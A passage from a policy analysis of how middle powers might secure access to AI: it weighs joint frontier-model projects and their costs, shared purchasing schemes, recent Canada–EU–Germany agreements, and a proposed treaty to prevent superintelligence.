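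Iran's experience shows why transferring skills matters. When it nationalised its oil industry in 1951, it gained the wells and the refinery, but the British company withdrew its technicians and Britain organised a boycott. Iranian oil exports almost stopped for three years. A government that took over a foreign-run data centre in a dispute would own the buildings and the chips, but would have to run them without the supplier's engineers, software updates or spare parts.

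Foreign products are still useful. Even a country following Woodward and Rogoyski's advice would buy its machines abroad, and running a copy of a model locally protects a country against an API cut-off. The American government also wants these sales. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the success of Washington's export programme may depend on meeting the demand for sovereignty. Buyers therefore have some room to ask for more control.

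Before paying in full, a government could demand a month-long test in which local engineers run the system without the supplier's staff or remote connections. If the engineers could not keep it running, the government would know what it still needed to buy.

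## Acting together: joint models, shared purchasing and treaties

Training a model costs the same whether five million people use it or five hundred million. Countries that train one together can split the training cost and each pay for their own use. This is the main economic argument for a joint project in the Oxford Martin School's blueprint. A coalition also offers suppliers a larger market, and it may control several steps in the chip supply chain, so a producer state that punishes one member risks losing supplies from the others.

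### How a coalition comes apart

Suppose a joint model costs 50 to build and would be worth 15 to each of five countries of equal size. None would build it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays 10 for a net gain of 5.

If the group publishes the weights, any member can leave, save its 10 and still use the model. The other four then pay 12.5 each, for a net gain of only 2.5. If another country leaves, the remaining three would have to pay almost 17 each for a model worth only 15 to each, so the project ends. Economists call this free riding, and the usual remedy is to give the model only to countries that pay.

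That remedy doesn't stop Washington from buying members off. It would have to offer the first country slightly more than 5, perhaps in chip licences or a new data centre. The next country would accept a little over 2.5, because its share of the bill would have risen. Washington could therefore spend about 7.5 on side deals to end a project that would have gained its members 25. But if every member pays its 10 up front, with no refund, a country that leaves gives up a model worth 15 and saves nothing. Washington would then have to offer the first country three times as much, and that country's departure would not raise anyone else's bill.

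Members also disagree about who gets the jobs and contracts. Brookings describes EU governments competing over where to put the computers, whose company will lead and whose data everyone will share, even though they already have a common budget and a common court. A coalition that includes Canada and Australia, without those shared institutions, could have at least as much trouble.

### A $500 billion project for the frontier

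*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a joint frontier developer might cost $500 billion over four years, a rough guess intended only to be of the right order of magnitude. Leicht wrote it just after the June cut-off and treats the joint developer as a fallback in case the best models prove decisive and Washington can't be trusted to supply them. He still prefers importing American models and bargaining over the terms.

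| Item | Cost over four years, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to protect voters and industries from the side effects | 80 |
| Salaries and recruitment | 65 |
| Rented machines and existing public supercomputers | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of American coding agents | 3 |
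| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht budgets too little for electricity and too much for senior researchers. He allows $3 billion for electricity and $10 billion for power stations and the grid. But his chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost nearly $4 billion a year at $80 a megawatt-hour and about twice that at European industrial prices. He also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but the salaries he suggests, $5 million to $8 million a year, add up to less than $5 billion. Neither error changes the total much, because more than half of the money goes on chips and the buildings that house them.

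The project would cost $125 billion a year. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but expects them to rely on their own ties with Washington for now. The table divides the yearly cost in proportion to GDP, using rounded 2025 figures.

| Member | GDP, in trillions of dollars | Yearly share with three members | Yearly share with six members |
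|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.0 | $105 billion | $74 billion |
| Canada | 2.3 | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| Australia | 1.8 | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Japan | 4.3 | – | $15 billion |
| Britain | 4.0 | – | $14 billion |
| South Korea | 1.9 | – | $7 billion |
| Cost as a share of members' GDP | | 0.50% | 0.35% |

Rich countries can afford half a per cent of GDP. NATO's members have promised to spend 3.5 per cent on core defence by 2035. But $105 billion is nearly half of the EU's yearly budget, so most of the European share would have to come from national treasuries or new joint debt.

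The price has probably risen since June. Reed (2026) reports that Leicht, in an interview recorded that month, expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion. By that estimate, a project starting now would cost $600 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the three founders' GDP each year.

Leicht wants the developer to work like a private company, with leaders chosen for their research record. Each member government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it, so that ministries would not interfere in technical decisions. Members would own shares in the developer but could not sell them early. They would commit most of their money at the start, for the reason the five-country example illustrates.

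### The Oxford blueprint

The Oxford Martin School's blueprint, published in November 2025, is more hopeful. It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. It assumes that training costs will grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 3.5, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion.

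These sums are much smaller than Leicht's because they cover only one run and one cluster. A developer also has to pay for experiments, staff and the next cluster. The blueprint says that its figures are not yearly budgets and that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

The proposed partnership would have a few core research sites and computing centres spread among its members. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and might receive licences in proportion to their contributions, an arrangement adapted from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The partnership would bet on new methods and on making AI reliable enough for hospitals and governments to trust, rather than trying to match American spending.

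Harack and Leicht disagree most about what happens if the project falls short. In Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, Harack argues that members would have stronger AI industries even if the partnership dissolved. Leicht thinks a model just behind the frontier wouldn't protect anyone in his worst case, in which Washington withholds decisive models. If Washington doesn't withhold them, he thinks countries would do better to import. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

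Leicht's reasoning is most convincing for cyber defence and other contested work. For routine work, a country can already download a slightly older model, so a joint model that falls short of the frontier would mainly be insurance against losing access to downloadable models too. A large coalition might reasonably pay a few billion dollars a year for that insurance, but not $125 billion.

### Chips, talent and time

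The EU's planned data centres would supply less than a quarter of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan. According to Brookings, the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories, the first of which should start operating around the middle of 2028. At 100,000 chips each, all seven would hold 700,000. The coalition would have to buy the rest of the 3 million in a market where Nvidia already struggles to meet demand. Nvidia might welcome another large customer, though, because it doesn't want to depend on a few American buyers.

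The Oxford Martin School is optimistic about talent because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California. It is good evidence that other countries produce excellent researchers, but only weak evidence that those who left would move back.

Leicht would pay recruits to move. He budgets for about seven founders on guaranteed packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, and for a technical staff of about 3,000. Another $10 billion would replace the shares recruits give up when they leave American companies. He particularly wants people from the leading developers because they know methods those companies have never published. He calls this a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage, and expects it to work less well as companies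 tell each employee less.

The project would also need software agents, which now do much of the work at the leading companies. At first it would have to rent American ones, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to develop rival frontier models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested Chinese open-weight agents as a substitute but thought they would make the task even harder.

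Leicht believes the project could release a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well. A large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build even without delays, so researchers would depend on rented machines for most of that time. He points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, but that was one government using familiar technology. ITER, a fusion reactor that the blueprint lists among its precedents, has seven partners. They signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, an AI project could not survive even a small part of that delay.

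### How Washington might respond

Most of the likely members can now buy Nvidia chips without an American licence. The Commerce Department could change that with a new rule, or with a private letter to Nvidia like the one it sent Anthropic. Leicht sees little reason for officials who restricted Fable 5 to let other governments buy what they need to build their own version.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold lithography machines, chemicals and, if South Korea joined, memory if Washington blocked chip sales. He thinks this could work because the coalition would ask only for sales to continue, and because Nvidia would lobby for this too, to protect its own supplies. He also expects American officials to dismiss the project as another European failure until it is well under way.

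However, the shield would be weakest for the coalition most likely to form. The EU makes lithography machines and optics, but the most important memory and photoresists come from South Korea and Japan, which Leicht expects to stay out. A chip embargo would also take effect faster than a threat to withhold lithography machines. The embargo would halt the project's expansion at once, while factories in Taiwan could keep using the Dutch machines they already have.

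Washington could also retaliate outside AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and told 80,000 Hours that no clever AI policy would solve this problem. Brookings advises against using supply chains as a weapon at all, because it expects threats to provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht doubts that any government will fund his project, and would support it only if access deals failed and politicians showed a real willingness to pay.

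### Shared purchasing in industrial AI

In September 2026, Brookings proposed a looser arrangement that it calls "modular sovereignty". Members would pool what needs scale, including large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets. Each country would control its own applications, decide where to use them and be free to keep its American suppliers. The group would adapt an existing open-weight model wherever that was safe and cheap.

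The plan concentrates on AI for machines and factories. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the coalition would focus on power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and military maintenance, where buyers might refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it was.

Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robots and industrial equipment, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. European and Korean manufacturers could help train such models without handing over their records by using *federated training*, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Noetra won't soon end anyone's reliance on American suppliers, because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and its model for robots working in the real world is due only around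 2030.

Governments would support the industry mostly by buying from it. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building works. If they committed 1 per cent of that to AI systems from coalition suppliers, companies could compete for €20 billion of orders every year, compared with at most €10 billion of public money in total from the gigafactory tender. Companies can borrow against signed orders, and governments would use money already in their budgets, so the EU would not need unanimous agreement on new joint debt.

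The purchasing would be reciprocal. A Korean company could bid to supply inspection robots to Polish railways, and a Polish company could bid for similar work in Korea. Both companies would have a larger market, and each government could choose among several suppliers. This would also reduce the danger that a protected national champion sells poor products to customers who have no alternative.

Public bodies might still pay more than they do now. If coalition products cost 20 per cent more than equivalent foreign ones, €20 billion would buy only as much equipment as €16.7 billion buys from foreign suppliers. Hospitals and railways would in effect pay a subsidy of €3.3 billion a year, and their managers would probably look for ways around the rule. World trade rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings wants governments to make full use of the security exceptions,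 which would be easier to defend for a power grid than for office software.

To discourage free riding, Brookings would give each member rights to the shared machines and models according to what it contributes. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single government could block them. Brookings contrasts two European precedents. Airbus was a company with capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no single organisation responsible for delivering a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Even Airbus, which began in 1970, did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

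The plan may not be cheaper than Leicht's. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and says European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. The plan's advantage is that governments could buy it in pieces. A shared testing centre or a joint order for railway robots would be useful even if nothing else followed, whereas a half-built frontier developer might be worth very little.

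### What governments have committed so far

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has been the most prominent advocate of middle-power cooperation. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, quoted by Hague (2026), he called for coalitions on particular issues among countries with enough in common to act together. Canada has since signed or announced many agreements, but only some involve money or legal duties.

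As part of their Sovereign Technology Alliance, Canada and Germany have announced investments in LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. They have also agreed to support Cohere, the Toronto developer, after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). In late October, Canada decided to buy a stake in Cohere, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026).

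The merger is a practical answer to the problem of rival champions because it gives both governments a reason to back the same company. But neither investment looks like the start of a joint frontier project. Leicht thinks LawZero's search for a new approach is unlikely to succeed, and doubts that companies such as Cohere can attract the best researchers. Ministers met again in Berlin in early November and discussed safety and common standards, but EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026) found no new funding terms or deadlines.

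The agreement that Canada and the EU announced in Montreal on 30 October covers far more subjects. Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of its technology measures had moved beyond proposals:

- Canada secured a place in the European supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian businesses access to its machines.
- The two sides' competition authorities made a separate pact.
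- Negotiators finished a digital trade agreement, which has not yet entered into force.

Joint AI infrastructure and undersea cables were still proposals, as was work towards members recognising each other's AI safety assessments. Recognition would be valuable to smaller members because a developer could submit one set of documents for both markets. Scott thinks a wider alliance with countries such as Brazil, Japan and South Korea might require tens of billions of dollars of investment and common technical standards that parliaments may be slow to adopt.

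Canada also has experience of shared purchasing, as the first non-EU country to join SAFE, the EU's programme for buying defence equipment. Canadian companies can now bid for SAFE contracts, according to *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published by the London defence institute RUSI. Governments could use similar rules to buy AI for power grids or hospitals, but they would first have to agree on what to buy.

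Britain can offer expertise in testing AI models. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute, and promised to publish guidance that July on evaluating models. She insisted that this cooperation did not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

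Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain is well placed to train foreign testers and develop common methods. Leading a group that the United States opposed would be harder, because the White House interrupted Britain's access to unreleased models this autumn. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but thinks it will need the support of both the United States and China.

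### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, have a more radical proposal, in which middle powers would start without the United States or China. Its aim is to stop anyone, including those two countries, from developing superintelligence. They argue that middle powers would otherwise have to ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it kept control of its AI and then respected their independence.

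The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. This protects the first countries to sign, which would not have to confront a superpower until enough others had joined. It would then work in stages:

1. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
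2. Countries that did dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system would face penalties. These would start with tighter export controls and could rise through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

The treaty would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty, and all members would impose that penalty together. A country considering a forbidden project would know what to expect and could not avoid the penalty by retaliating against a single member.

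The population threshold would be harder to reach than the GDP threshold. The EU, Canada and Australia have about 21 per cent of the world's GDP but only 6 per cent of its people. With India, they would easily pass both. Without India, they would need a group of countries like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh to join, and those governments may care more about getting AI than about preventing it.

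Under the plan, membership would ideally then spread by itself, because the disadvantages of staying outside would grow with the coalition. Eventually the United States or China might join to isolate the other, which would be left with few trading partners.

The proposed treaty depends on some large assumptions. According to the paper, the first country to automate AI research could gain a lead that only grows, and eventually dominate everyone else. If so, a superpower that believed it was close to winning would accept enormous temporary losses, and the paper acknowledges that even complete isolation might not stop it. The treaty would therefore have to take effect early, before most governments were convinced of the danger.

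Members would also have to accept losses. While the United States stayed outside the treaty, import restrictions could deprive a German hospital of the American models that other German policies are trying to secure. A country that refused to join would keep those models and still benefit if the treaty prevented a catastrophe. This is the free-rider problem again, but members would have to give up much more. The threat of force is even less believable, since both superpowers have nuclear weapons.

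The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have been cited as precedents for trade restrictions. But the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The 1997 landmine ban is a closer parallel, because Canada led it without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, though none of those three ever has. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared Russia. Middle powers can evidently agree on a ban without the superpowers, but some members will abandon it when they think a rival's weapons put them in danger.

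### Whether middle powers have that much leverage

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the proposed treaty's honesty about what its goal would require, but takes the plan as evidence that the goal is out of reach. He argues that members would have to stake everything on it, with no easy way out, even though each would have a strong incentive to make its own deal with Washington. He also doubts that any American government would let other countries dictate how it develops AI.

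He makes the same objection to milder efforts, such as using European law or UN "red lines" to influence American developers. He argues that these efforts worked best when few politicians were paying attention and mid-level officials could agree on technical rules. Now that AI is a major political issue, a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to fight it. He also thinks these efforts do harm, because they let American opponents portray safety rules as a foreign imposition and lead middle-power governments to suspect that safety advocates care more about the world than about their own country.

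Leicht would rather see those advocates help countries withstand AI misuse, protect workers' incomes and write better national strategies. Criminals may well target rich countries with weak defences first, and a government that can't regulate a foreign model has good reason to pay for protection against it. Such a government would still need test results or developers' reports to know what to prepare for.

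The treaty's supporters reject the charge that they neglect national interests. They argue that if superintelligence could kill everyone or give one state permanent control, preventing it is in every country's interest. Leicht answers that nobody has had much success in persuading governments. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the danger is small.

Leicht's own project relies on supply-chain threats similar to the treaty's. He accepts that countries important to chipmaking have leverage, although he thinks using it to halt AI development would be economically suicidal. The two plans differ mainly in what Washington would have to concede. American officials might let Nvidia keep selling chips abroad to avoid losing Dutch chipmaking machines, but they are much less likely to give up a technology they believe will decide the contest with China.

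Some advocates defend red lines as preparation, so that governments would have a text ready if AI became an urgent public concern. Chatham House (2026) made a similar argument in March. It considered global coordination close to impossible under present conditions and advised states and companies to plan for what they would do after an AI-driven crisis. A serious accident might make Washington and Beijing willing to discuss limits they now reject. It might also lead both to keep their best models at home, as the United States briefly did in June after a much smaller scare.
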